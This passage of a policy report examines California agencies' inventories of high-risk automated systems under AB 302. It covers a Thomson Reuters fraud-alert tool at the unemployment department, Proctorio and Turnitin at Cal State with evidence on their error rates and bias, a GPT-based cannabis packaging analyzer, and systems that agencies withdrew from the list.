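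If the department's final decision on someone who never replied was "fraud", the test would also have counted a false alert as a success whenever an honest claimant gave up. The rest of the published evaluation listed eight features, including street-level maps, and the tool had all of them, but this does not show how well the tool works.

The department wrote that some information remained proprietary and that it would ask for changes to the contract terms to get full access. In February 2025, it was still identifying "constraints and limitations" in what Thomson Reuters had provided about the algorithms and rules.

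The 2026 entry adds little. The department says it uses measures such as match quality and false positives to assess the tool, but gives no results. It says that if it detected bias, it would analyze the problem and take corrective action. It mentions internal reviews but doesn't say whether any of them compared error rates between groups. It cites no research under the heading for research on the tool's use.

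### Four answers about the same tool

Within two years, the department gave four different answers about whether it had such a tool:

| Date | Audience | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Technology department's survey | No high-risk automated systems |
| February 2025 | Legislature | Thomson Reuters tool in use since December 2020 |
| May 2025 | CalMatters | Refused to say whether the algorithm was in use |
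| June 2026 | Second report | High-risk system, in use |

Based on the February 2025 report, the California Employment Development Department was very likely using the tool when it gave its first answer, "no". According to the department, the tool prevented fraudulent claims between January and September 2024. The survey deadline, 30 August, fell within that period.

The remaining legal argument is that the tool was not high-risk because it only prompted staff to ask for documents. This argument is weak because AB 302 covers systems that merely assist a decision. The department also accepted the high-risk label a year later, without describing any change that would explain it.

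The department had interpreted a reporting requirement narrowly before. A 2020 law required it to tell the Legislature how many workers it had found ineligible, including those it had disqualified. It reported 705,000 disqualified or denied claims, although it had disqualified 3.4 million for procedural reasons alone over the same period. When the Legislative Analyst's Office asked about the difference, the department said it had not counted violations of state procedural rules. This makes it more plausible that the department also read the 2024 survey narrowly on purpose, though it doesn't prove it.

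The department justified its refusal in May 2025 by citing the need to keep fraud detection confidential. State law lets it generalize or omit details of its methods in the annual assessment, which is reasonable, since a criminal who knew how many claims from one address would trigger an alert could stop just below that number. But the department had named the tool, its vendor and its starting date to the Legislature three months earlier, and Thomson Reuters had advertised California as a customer in 2021. Confirming that the tool was still running would have given criminals no new information. Publishing its error rates would also help claimants and lawmakers far more than anyone planning a fraud.

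### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

EPIC filed its complaint on 3 January 2024. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Thomson Reuters, halt the practices and consider having the company delete the system. The complaint's main example of harm is California's 600,000 mistaken suspensions.

EPIC makes two main legal arguments. Under the FTC Act, a business practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. EPIC argues that benefit claimants can't avoid a system they don't know about, and that Thomson Reuters did not adequately test it. Through a records request, EPIC found that the D.C. agency had no documents on accuracy testing. EPIC also argues that the scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile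 information about people for decisions on credit, jobs and some government benefits.

The first argument is stronger on harm than on benefits. EPIC writes that people the tool does not flag gain nothing from it. That overlooks people whose identities criminals would otherwise have used, and Thomson Reuters' claim that screening out risky cases speeds up payment for everyone else. The freeze is poor evidence for that claim, but a regulator would still have to weigh faster payment as a possible benefit.

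The complaint contains allegations, not findings. The FTC doesn't have to act on such a request and normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the filing alone doesn't show whether the agency opened one.

Thomson Reuters said in the 2021 press release that the product gives agencies guidance about risk, and that the agencies then take whatever action they consider appropriate. In California, it was indeed the department that stopped the payments. The department calls the tool's output one of many factors in assessing risk. Both statements make the tool's role sound limited, but in December 2020 the department stopped more than a million people's benefits based on an alert.

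The company has also tried to keep the product outside the credit reporting law. According to EPIC, its website says customers may not use Fraud Detect as a factor in establishing a person's eligibility for government benefits. California's entry says the department uses the tool to support requests for information that "help determine unemployment insurance eligibility". These statements are just about compatible if the department decides eligibility from the documents and uses the score only to prompt the request for them. They are much harder to reconcile with a freeze imposed before the documents were requested.

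If the Fair Credit Reporting Act did apply, claimants could dispute a wrong record directly with Thomson Reuters, and the company would generally have 30 days to investigate it free of charge. California's entry doesn't describe any way to do this. A claimant can send documents to the department or win before a judge, but the mistaken address or jail record may stay in the company's database and trigger another alert on the next claim.

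## Exam proctoring and AI-writing detection at California State University

The two university tools on the list also look for dishonesty, but in students rather than benefit claimants. Proctorio monitors students through their computers while they take exams at home. Turnitin's AI-writing detector estimates how much of an essay came from a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Both send their results to an instructor, who may ignore them, lower a grade or report the student for misconduct. According to the California Department of Technology inventory, the university classed both as high-risk because their "automated decisions" affected students' academic records and finances.

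Proctorio and Turnitin deny that their products decide anything. Proctorio writes on its blog that the institution chooses the settings, reviews the flags and judges whether anyone cheated, and Turnitin likewise leaves any finding of misconduct to the instructor. Both products still assist a decision, which is enough under AB 302. But if the instructor is the main safeguard, much depends on what the instructor sees and how carefully they check it.

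### How Proctorio turns behavior into a number

Proctorio runs as a Chrome extension. According to the university's entry, it collects face and gaze detection data, mouse position, IP address, browser information and sound from the student's surroundings. Instructors can also have it record the screen, the web pages a student visits, an ID card and a 360-degree video of the room.

The software uses face detection, which checks whether a face is on camera but not whose face it is. ATI, a testing company, explains on its help page *Does Proctorio use facial recognition?* that the absence of a face for a set period can indicate that the student has looked away or left. If the software fails to detect the face of a student sitting at a desk, it can therefore treat that student as having left.

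An instructor manual on a campus website, Cal State Fullerton's *Proctorio Gradebook Overview*, describes how the recording becomes a "suspicion level":

1. The instructor gives each kind of behavior a weight. Looking away, noise, copying and pasting, and leaving the exam page are typical examples.
2. The software goes through the recording and marks the frames in which it detects those behaviors.
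3. It compares each student with the rest of the class and flags unusual behavior as an "abnormality". This requires more than three exam attempts.
4. It combines the marked frames and the abnormalities into a percentage, then lists the class with the most suspicious students at the top, in red.

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of the software in which the level ran from 0 to 100. By default, levels up to 35 were low, 36 to 59 were medium, and 60 or more were high.

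The level depends on weights that the instructor can change even after the exam, so a level of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance that the student cheated. When Bergmans and colleagues gave more weight to sound, one student's level rose from 36 to 62 on the same recording. Comparing students with their classmates is also a questionable way to measure honesty, because a student who reads questions aloud or has a tic will stand out, and students who all cheat in the same way may look normal.

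Proctorio says the suspicion level is zero unless an administrator changes the settings. Bergmans and colleagues found a default profile that gave weight to most behaviors, though the company may have since changed it. The second report does not specify the settings Cal State instructors use, so even a good accuracy figure for the software would not show how it performs at the university.

### Whether it catches cheating

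Bergmans and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam under Proctorio and asked six to cheat and five to act nervous. The other 19 behaved normally. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had which role.

Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters. The staff caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. Some of the cheaters ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a window, so they could look up answers outside it. Others got help through a voice call or a messaging app, and one used paper notes and a phone. The researchers then tried to design settings to catch each cheater individually, but they found none that worked for three of the six.

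The software did not flag any honest students either, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because nobody reached the high band under the default settings. The highest level in the group, 51, belonged to an honest student. Only one cheater ranked in the top fifth, the group that another Dutch university recommended checking by hand.

A test with six cheaters is too small to support the conclusion by Bergmans and colleagues that Proctorio's ability to detect cheating was "very close to zero". A system that caught 39 percent of such cheaters would still miss all six about one time in twenty ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$). The cheaters were also unusually skilled volunteers who could plan together, and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on technical methods. Proctorio may do better against an ordinary student who has a friend in the room. But an earlier informal test at Twente found that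 cheat sheets were virtually undetectable, and using one takes no technical skill.

The best argument for the software is that it may discourage cheating even if it rarely detects any. Most of the Twente students believed it would. Dendir and Maxwell, whose study Bergmans and colleagues summarize, found that scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20 percent after the courses introduced a rival product, Respondus Monitor. Less cheating could plausibly explain a drop that large, though anxiety about being watched may account for some of it. Bergmans and colleagues compare online proctoring to a placebo, which works only as long as people believe in it.

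Under the heading for research, the university's entry lists four points in favor of online proctoring: it saves students travel, works on slow internet connections, fits into existing learning platforms and is generally popular with students. The entry doesn't address how many cheaters the software catches or how many honest students it flags.

### Faces the software does not detect

Researchers at the University of Louisville measured how the proctoring product Respondus Monitor treated students with different skin tones. Their study, *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), covered 357 students in four large science courses in fall 2020. Like Proctorio, Respondus Monitor flags students whose faces it can't find.

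| Respondus Monitor, averages per exam | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Flags of all kinds | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Women with darker skin had the most flags. To check whether behavior explained the gap, the researchers watched 298 of the videos. They found no significant difference between the groups in signs of cheating, noise or leaving the frame. Students with darker skin were slightly more likely to have light behind them or to one side, but the researchers doubted this could explain such a large gap in flags.

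The software also appears to have been bad at detecting possible cheating. The researchers saw signs of it in 12 of the videos, but the software had rated eight of these as low priority for review and only two as high. About 13 percent of all students had a high rating, so those who showed signs of cheating were hardly more likely to get one than students overall. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable rate, but Respondus itself tells instructors that its flags include more false positives than true positives.

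The evidence on Proctorio's own face detection is more disputed. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* describes an analysis by Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher. Satheesan found that file names in Proctorio's browser extension matched those of OpenCV, a free face detection program, and that the model failed to recognize Black faces more than half the time. Proctorio objects that FairFace, the collection of photos used in such tests, includes composite images and photos of photos, which are unlike a webcam picture of someone taking an exam.

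This is a reasonable objection to the overall failure rate, since a student looking into a webcam should be easier to detect. It explains the difference between races less well, because the photos of all groups come from the same collection. Proctorio also says that outside auditors found no measurable bias, but their audit was still not public when a Dutch human rights body considered the question in December 2022, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

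The Dutch case began with Robin Pocornie, a student at VU Amsterdam who had trouble logging in to exams during the pandemic and suspected that the software could not detect her face because of her dark skin. In an interim decision, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough grounds to suspect discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to refute it. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) reports that in its final ruling in October 2023, the institute found no discrimination in this individual case but criticized the university for handling the complaint carelessly.

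Proctorio writes in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that Pocornie got into each of 15 exams within a minute, except for one two-minute delay that it blamed on her glasses. If those records are right, they are good evidence about her logins, but they don't show how often the software loses track of darker faces during an exam, which is where the Louisville researchers found the gap.

### What Turnitin's percentage means

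A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors measure this directly. They use a language model to calculate how probable each word $w_i$ was, given the words before it, and average the logarithms over the $n$ words of the text:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

If the average is above some cutoff, the detector labels the text machine-written. A person who writes plain, conventional sentences will also get a high average, so the detector can mislabel their work.

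Turnitin trained its detector, a neural network, on human and AI-generated academic writing, and the network learned which patterns distinguish the two. The company says it took care to include second-language writers in the training data. It also says it can't always explain individual predictions in simple terms.

The network gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. The software counts sentences above a threshold as AI-written and shows the instructor the percentage of sentences that are above it. If 15 of an essay's 50 sentences are over the threshold, the result is 30 percent, however far above it they score. The software ignores lists, headings and references, and needs at least 300 words of ordinary prose. It replaces results from 1 to 19 percent with an asterisk because false positives are a particular concern in that range.

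In the second report, the university incorrectly says that Turnitin "quantifies the likelihood" that a student used generative AI. Turnitin's percentage is an estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" could take it as the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI.

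Reading a Turnitin score as the probability of guilt can hurt a student or help one. An instructor who takes 98 percent to mean near-certain guilt is overconfident, because the score doesn't reflect how common AI use is in the class. Reading 30 percent as "probably innocent" is also a mistake. If Turnitin's figures are right, fewer than one in a hundred honest essays score 20 percent or higher.

### How often detectors are wrong

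Turnitin aims for a false positive rate below 1 percent, counting an honest essay as a false positive only if it scores above 20 percent. Before each update, the company tests the detector on more than 700,000 academic papers from before the release of ChatGPT. This is a sensible design because almost none of those papers can contain AI writing. But the company also uses the results to adjust the detector, so the test is not fully independent. The false positive rate for some kinds of writer can also be much higher than the average.

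In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, a post about the early version, Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, gave a separate false positive rate of about 4 percent for single sentences. If those errors were spread randomly, an honest essay of 50 sentences would have two on average, and fewer than one essay in 10,000 would have the ten needed to reach 20 percent. So if the real rate for whole essays is close to 1 percent, the errors must cluster in particular essays, presumably because of the author's style. A student with that style could be flagged repeatedly, and an instructor might wrongly take the third flag as confirmation of the first two.

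The company accepts that it will miss some AI writing in exchange. It says that an essay marked as 50 percent AI-written could contain as much as 65 percent. The newest language models it lists as detectable date from March 2026, so its results may be worse for text from later models.

Independent tests from 2026 show that error rates vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested seven detection methods on academic documents written by non-native English writers from 2018 to 2022. Four methods based on simple word statistics wrongly labeled at least 99.8 percent of the documents as AI. Two newer methods, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, had false positive rates of 25 and 20 percent, while a third, DetectLLM-LRR, was wrong only 0.2 percent of the time. A method that labels nearly everything as AI has a useless cutoff for that kind of text, so the worst figures are a poor guide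 to how a well-calibrated product would perform, though they show what can happen when someone applies a cutoff to writing it does not suit.

Commercial detectors did much better on university application essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false positive rates for the plain "AI" label. The rates rose when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use. Counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident results together made GPTZero's rate about ten times as high.

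Neither study gives an error rate for Turnitin. The good results for GPTZero and Pangram make Turnitin's claim of an error rate below 1 percent believable, but they don't confirm it.

The best-known evidence of bias comes from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. According to Schnell, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6 percent, even though AI had now helped write them.

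The seven detectors were Originality.ai, Quil.org, Sapling, OpenAI's own classifier, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. Turnitin was not among them, and detectors have changed a great deal since, so 61 percent can't be taken as an error rate for Cal State. The result about the 89 essays is still a useful warning against running a suspicious essay through one detector after another until one flags it.

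In the second report, the university concedes that outside studies have found false positives, especially for non-native English writing and "simple, formulaic essays". It also repeats Turnitin's admission that AI detection is an "imperfect science". This is more candid than anything the corrections and employment departments wrote about errors in their own tools, but the university doesn't mention checking for false positives on its own campuses.

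### Ten thousand essays

Suppose instructors run 10,000 essays through a detector that flags 80 percent of AI-written essays and 1 percent of human-written ones. Turnitin says its false positive rate is at most 1 percent, while the 80 percent is an assumption. As with fraud alerts, the share of flags that are false depends on the base rate, which here is the share of essays that AI wrote.

| | 5% of essays AI-written | 40% of essays AI-written |
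|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 500 | 4,000 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 400 | 3,200 |
| AI-written essays missed | 100 | 800 |
| Honest essays | 9,500 | 6,000 |
| Honest essays flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Share of false alerts | 19% | 1.8% |

If 5 percent of essays are AI-written, nearly one alert in five concerns an honest student, compared with fewer than one in fifty if 40 percent are. In a British survey of undergraduates from December 2024, 18 percent said they had submitted work that included AI-generated text. If 18 percent of essays were AI-written, about 5 percent of alerts would be false. The share of essays written by AI is probably lower than the share of students who have submitted AI-generated text, though, because those students may not do it every time.

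Suppose that non-native writers wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 essays, and that the detector wrongly flags 3 percent of their honest essays but only 0.5 percent of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate would still be 1 percent, so the company's claim would remain true. If 5 percent of essays in both groups were written with AI, the detector would flag 57 honest essays by non-native writers and 38 by others. Non-native writers would have written a fifth of the essays but received 60 percent of the false alerts. About 42 percent of the alerts about them would be false, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. If AI use were 40 percent in both groups, those shares would fall to about 5 percent and 1 percent.

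A student's risk of a false alert also grows with the number of essays. If the false alert rate were 1 percent per essay and errors were independent, someone who honestly writes 40 essays for a degree would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false alert ($1 - 0.99^{40}$). If errors cluster by writing style, fewer students get false alerts, but those who do get several.

Even a correct alert does not prove misconduct. Grammarly, which many students use to fix spelling, can also rewrite whole passages with AI. Turnitin says its detector mostly ignores Grammarly's corrections but will probably flag the rewriting. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes how detectors can unfairly lead to punishment for students who use AI legitimately to present their own ideas, while a student who has a chatbot write everything can run the text through a "humanizer", software designed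 to evade detection. Turnitin says it can detect the use of some humanizers but won't name them.

### Human review, training and appeals

The university lists somewhat different safeguards for the two tools:

| Safeguard in the second report | Proctorio | Turnitin |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before discipline | Not mentioned | Required for all flagged work |
| Appeal | Of grades and reported cheating | Of any academic integrity action, with independent review |
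| Training for instructors | Required | Provided |
| Accuracy figures | None | None |
| Audit for bias | None | None |

Instructors may well review Proctorio's flags too, since the product is designed for that, but their reviews may not be thorough. EFF, the digital rights group that supported AB 302, cites a finding by ProctorU, another proctoring company, that only about 10 percent of faculty members watched the video. ProctorU released that figure when it stopped selling proctoring by AI alone.

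Even careful reviewers tend to rely on the software to decide what to watch. At Twente, reviewers found full recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had highlighted, and they only spot-checked recordings with a level of 20 or lower. A reviewer who works this way can clear an honest student the software flagged, but is unlikely to notice a cheater it missed.

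Reviewing an AI-writing alert is harder than reviewing a proctoring alert because there is no recording to watch. Turnitin's older plagiarism checker shows the source a passage matches, so an instructor can see whether the student quoted it properly. The AI detector highlights sentences but can't show a source for them. The instructor has to rely on other signs, such as invented quotations, or talk to the student about the essay.

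Turnitin doesn't show its AI report to students, so an accused student may not see the evidence unless the instructor downloads and shares it. To appeal a false alert, students have to prove they wrote their own essays, which is easiest if they kept drafts. *Is faulty tech worth it for California schools?*, a 2025 investigation by CalMatters and The Markup republished by LAist, describes Nilka Desiree Abbas, a community college student who got a zero after her professor accused her of using ChatGPT. Abbas, a native Spanish speaker, said she had not used it. She passed the course, but afterward photographed her progress on assignments to have proof.

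The same investigation includes accounts from students at Cal State Northridge. Joshua Hurst said Turnitin had flagged an assignment that he had cleaned up with Grammarly but had not written with ChatGPT. His professor did not lower his grade, which is how human review is supposed to work. Hurst now runs his writing through two checkers before submitting it. Another student, in her first year of college, said she added typos to make her writing look less machine-generated. These are individual accounts, but they show that AI detection also burdens students whom nobody has accused, which appeals can't remedy.

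Formal procedures also help only if instructors use them. Instructors told the Louisville researchers that proctoring results were often the main way they identified cheating, but that they rarely reported cases to the college. In the official figures there, however, the software was never the primary evidence in a reported case and supported the allegation in only three. Both can be true if instructors settle most cases themselves. At Cal State, the promise of human review before "disciplinary action" may not cover an instructor who takes points off without reporting the case, though the student could still appeal the grade.

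The second report has no figures on alerts, accusations, appeals or reversals for either tool. If most appeals succeeded, that could mean the tools are often wrong or that the appeals process works well, and readers would need the number of alerts to tell which. The university presumably has records of formal cases, so it could publish at least some of these figures.

### What the campuses have done

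Cal Poly San Luis Obispo is the only Cal State campus known to have dropped either tool. It canceled its Turnitin contract in 2024, after spending $171,000 since 2020. The campus said too few faculty members used the software to justify the cost, so the cancellation doesn't show that it found Turnitin inaccurate. The second report lists Proctorio for the whole university without naming campuses, so it doesn't indicate whether any campus has stopped using Proctorio.

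The other campuses kept paying for Turnitin. In 2025, the university spent more than $1.1 million on it, including an extra $163,000 for the AI detector. Administrators from the chancellor's office and Northridge who sometimes teach defended the licenses but told the reporters they did not use Turnitin in their own courses.

Some instructors have changed their exams instead. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) reports that after the university bought ChatGPT for its campuses, many professors turned to handwritten or multiple-choice tests in class, while others relied on detectors such as Turnitin. In the second report, the university rejects supervised exams as a replacement for Proctorio because they cost too much, and says that in-class writing takes too many resources to suit every course. These objections are fair for students who live far from a campus, but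 less convincing for a class that already meets in person.

Hurst said Turnitin flagged his work in the spring of 2024, months before the August deadline for the state's first survey. Northridge answered that survey and named no high-risk system. If the flag came from the AI detector, as his account suggests, at least one instructor there was already using a tool that the university now reports as high-risk.

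## Systems at the edge of the legal definition

The six systems in use fit AB 302's definition fairly clearly, because each gives staff or instructors a score, flag or recommendation about a particular person. The definition is harder to apply to the other systems that agencies reported in 2025. Two of these are on the list although the state says they are not in use, and agencies withdrew another seven.

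### The cannabis packaging analyzer

California bans cannabis packaging that is attractive to children, such as packaging with cartoons or imitations of candy wrappers. The Department of Cannabis Control built an image analyzer to help spot violations. A user uploads a photo, and an OpenAI model checks it using a prompt that refers directly to the department's regulations, then produces a report on features that may break the rules. According to the department's *About CPIA*, the analyzer runs on GPT-5.2, with the older GPT-4.1 as a backup.

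The second report lists the analyzer as "in development", but the department's staff were already using it. In early 2026, the department told the California State Auditor that it had finished the internal version in November 2025 and used it in desk reviews of possible violations, according to a follow-up page to the auditor's *Unclear Rules and Insufficient Enforcement Hamper Its Ability to Identify Packaging*. Staff check the output and decide as a group. By the department's account, then, the state had seven high-risk systems in use when it published the report, rather than six.

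"In development" better describes the public version, which lets cannabis businesses check a design before they print it, but that version too was available when the technology department released its list. Lange reports in *California Cannabis Regulators Launch AI Packaging Compliance Tool* that the cannabis department launched it as a beta on 8 June 2026, four days earlier.

The two versions fit AB 302 differently. The staff version assists a decision by state employees that can lead to a fine or a license suspension. The public version mainly helps a business make its own packaging choices, and the California Department of Cannabis Control says in its *FAQ* that it never receives the results. If only the public version existed, the department could reasonably argue that no state decision was involved.

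Even the staff version may fall outside the legal definition, because AB 302 protects natural persons and a cannabis license often belongs to a company. The department addressed this by naming "business owner(s)" as the people affected. That makes more sense for a small shop whose owner would personally bear the loss than for a large corporation.

### What agreement with inspectors proves

The department tested the analyzer on hundreds of images and compared its results with those of staff inspectors. It reported "very comparable results" but no figures. This is more testing than most entries on the list describe, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the images broke the rules. If inspectors had approved 240 out of 300 images, for example, a tool that approved everything would agree with them 80 percent of the time.

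Inspectors are also an unreliable standard. In the August 2025 audit, the California State Auditor reviewed 80 cases from complaints and inspections. Staff had found 43 of the products attractive to children, and the auditors agreed with all 43. Staff had cleared the other 37, and the auditors disagreed with 13 of those decisions. An analyzer that copied the inspectors perfectly would therefore have missed 13 of the 56 products that the auditors considered attractive to children, or about 23 percent. The auditors called the judgment subjective and did not claim that the 13 products broke the rules. But staff had also contradicted themselves, objecting to the word "punch" in one case and accepting "Tropicana Punch" a few months later.

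Lange's publication, Cannabis Business Times, tried the public version of the analyzer on two packages from the audit, a crispy rice bar and a vape with a picture of an ice cream cone. The analyzer labeled both "potentially noncompliant", although the department had cleared them. Two packages are too few to measure how often the analyzer and the department agree, but they show that a business can get a warning about a design the department has accepted.

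A favorable result from the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Cannabis Product Image Analyzer* gives a business little assurance either, so the tool is useful to a cautious owner mainly as a source of warnings. In its disclaimer, the department tells users not to rely on the output and warns that the result for the same image may change from day to day. The department can still find a violation after the analyzer has rated a package likely compliant. A business that disagrees with a result can email the department to ask for a staff review.

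There is still a decent case for building it. More than 110,000 new products entered California's legal market in 2024, and a department official informally estimated that approving all their packaging would take at least 100 more employees. An inconsistent second opinion may be better than none, especially if it leads staff to recheck a package they would have cleared.

The audit also describes a low-tech alternative, a scoring sheet that the department designed in December 2024. Staff would rate seven criteria from 0 to 3 points each and add up the points. The total could influence the same decision as the analyzer, but AB 302 probably wouldn't cover it, because an employee filling in a form isn't a computational process derived from statistics or AI. Whether the law covers a score therefore depends partly on how the agency produces it, even when the consequences for the business are identical.

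### The trial with job applications

One Cal State campus was developing a customized GPT in the spring of 2025 to identify job applicants who met a position's minimum qualifications. Its output was meant to help decide who advanced to the next stage. The university stopped the trial in October 2025. The second report doesn't name the campus or explain why the trial ended.

Employment is one of the six areas AB 302 names, so the tool's subject matter clearly fits the definition. Whether it would have assisted with "discretionary" decisions is less clear. Checking whether an applicant has a required license takes almost no discretion, but deciding whether five years in a related job counts as "equivalent experience" takes some. A language model is attractive for this work mainly because applications have to be interpreted, which suggests that the tool would have assisted with discretionary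 decisions.

It is also unclear whether the model ever affected a real applicant. The entry lists job applicants as the people affected and human review as the only safeguard, but it describes the tool as still being developed by the campus. AB 302 covers systems under development, so the trial belonged in the inventory while it was running. The law has no category for abandoned systems, so the university could have argued for leaving the trial out after October.

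Including the tool was the better choice, because a trial can deny someone an interview as easily as a permanent system can. But when asked for research on the tool, the university answered "N/A – POC discontinued" (POC means "proof of concept"). That answer removes most of the entry's value, because another agency considering the same idea would want to know whether the model rejected qualified people.

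The timing suggests that new state rules are one possible reason the trial ended. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced rules, effective 1 October 2025, on automated systems in hiring. The rules clarify that using such a system may be illegal if it harms applicants because of race, gender, disability or another protected characteristic, and they require employers to keep the system's data for at least four years. No document connects these rules to the end of the trial, and the campus may have found that the tool worked badly.

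At least one campus responded to the rules by restricting AI. Cal State Fullerton's *Recruitment Process*, a guide for hiring managers, cites them and says that a person must do the screening and ranking, without tools such as ChatGPT. This goes further than the rules, which don't ban automated screening. There is no evidence that Fullerton was the campus that ran the trial.

### Seven systems that agencies withdrew

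Johnson wrote that agencies had first flagged six other systems as high-risk and later decided they were not. The California Department of Technology lists seven such systems from six agencies. Caltrans, the state's transportation department, withdrew two of them.

All six agencies gave the same two reasons in nearly the same words: the system did not materially affect any natural person, and it did not produce a simplified output that assisted or replaced human decisions. Such uniform wording is weak evidence that each agency thought hard about its own system, so the reasons that differ are more informative.

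| Agency | System | Additional reason | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Regenerative Medicine | SentinelOne Managed Detection & Response | It monitors cybersecurity | Largely |
| California Science Center | Avigilon Control Center | The automated features are disabled | No, but the claim is specific |
| Caltrans | Traffic Mobility Insights | It informs broad research | Partly |
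| Caltrans | Vulnerable Roadside Users | It informs broad research | Partly |
| Department of Finance | Legislative Bill Analysis | None | Partly |
| Health Care Access and Information | Funding Portal | Eligibility decisions use no AI, statistics or data analytics | No |
| Department of Rehabilitation | Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling | It uses only compilations of data | No |

The cybersecurity tool is the easiest case. AB 302 excludes firewalls and antivirus software, and a service that watches for intruders is similar. An alert about an employee's computer might occasionally lead to discipline, but that isn't the tool's purpose.

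The Science Center, a museum in Los Angeles, uses Avigilon's software to manage security cameras. It said its operations managers had confirmed that the automated features were off and that it had no plans to turn them on. A disabled feature has no output, so this is a good reason if it's true, and the museum at least asked the people who run the cameras. But someone could turn the features on long before the next yearly survey.

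Caltrans' traffic tool doesn't score individuals either. The department's *From Hours to Minutes* describes the tool, Traffic Mobility Insights, as a platform where engineers ask questions in plain English about 10 terabytes of roadway data and 33 billion mobility records. Caltrans' safety platform combines more than 30 datasets to identify dangerous locations, and appears to be the finished version of the "Vulnerable Roadside Users" system.

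But the tools are meant for more than "broad transportation research." In a slide presentation, Caltrans (2025) listed better infrastructure investments as a benefit of the traffic tool and finding places that need safety improvements as a benefit of the safety tool. The State of California's *Vulnerable roadway users safety project* likewise describes the safety tool as a way to find locations that need better infrastructure. Choosing which crossing to rebuild is a discretionary decision, and a list of dangerous crossings looks a lot like a classification. Caltrans' arguments that the safety tool has no simplified output and does not assist decisions are therefore doubtful.

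Caltrans's remaining argument is that the tools don't materially affect natural persons. In the ordinary sense they do, because someone could die at a dangerous crossing that the safety tool misses. But AB 302's definition of "high-risk" refers to "access to, or approval for" things such as housing and education, which suggests that it covers decisions about particular people. Without a limit of this kind, the inventory would have to include every model that helps the state choose where to build a road or clear brush. Caltrans probably reached the right result, mostly for this reason.

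The same limit probably excludes the Department of Finance's system, which Johnson described as AI for analyzing bills. If the software suggests supporting or opposing a bill, that is a recommendation, but it would affect people only through a law that applies to everyone, after elected officials had voted. The department could have explained this in a sentence, but its published statement doesn't describe the system's output.

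The statement about the Funding Portal is more worrying. The Department of Health Care Access and Information wrote that the portal doesn't use machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". If that is correct, the portal falls outside AB 302 even if it rejects people automatically, like the hand-coded benefit rules in CalWIN. But the portal could still use statistics to rank eligible applicants. The department also doesn't explain who applies through the portal. If individuals apply for money, the claim that no natural person is materially affected can't be true of the portal as a whole, though it may be true of its automated parts.

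### The rehabilitation department's modeling

The Department of Rehabilitation helps people with disabilities prepare for and find work. It withdrew a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" because, it said, the processes "employ only compilations of data", which AB 302 excludes.

The system's name makes this hard to accept without more explanation. "Data analytics" is one of the four origins in AB 302's definition, and "modeling" sounds much like another, "statistical modeling". A compilation is a collection of records, while a model calculates something from them. Every system on California's list uses compiled data. If that were enough for exclusion, the static risk score would be excluded too, because it is calculated from a compilation of criminal records.

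The withdrawn system may only forecast caseloads and budgets, though. Agencies often give simple spreadsheets impressive names, and "case services" is also a budget category. The California Department of Rehabilitation's *2025 May Revision* (2025) budgets $250 million for case services in the 2025–26 fiscal year and estimates caseloads by applying trend analysis to historical data. If the withdrawn system does only this kind of forecasting, its output is a total, such as the 156,400 cases that the department expected to serve that year, rather than a personal score used to approve or deny someone's application.

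Even a forecast of totals can affect individuals. When the California Department of Rehabilitation lacks the resources to serve everyone eligible, federal rules require it to serve people with the most significant disabilities first. In May 2025, the department projected that it could serve all eligible applicants in 2025–26, but warned that it had no room for a large increase. It still expected to avoid a waiting list when the state enacted the budget, but has since started one. According to its undated notice *Order of Selection for Vocational Rehabilitation Services*, the number of people in the program rose significantly, along with costs, and all new eligible applicants now have to wait. The department serves the highest-priority category first and, within each category, serves people in order of application date.

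No source connects the withdrawn system to the forecast or the waiting list, but the example shows how similar a planning tool can be to one used to make decisions about individuals. A model that predicts next year's caseload affects access to services only indirectly, through a budget, so the reasoning that excludes Caltrans' tools would also exclude it. A model that estimates the severity of one applicant's disability, or the cost of that person's services, would be high-risk under almost any reading of the definition.

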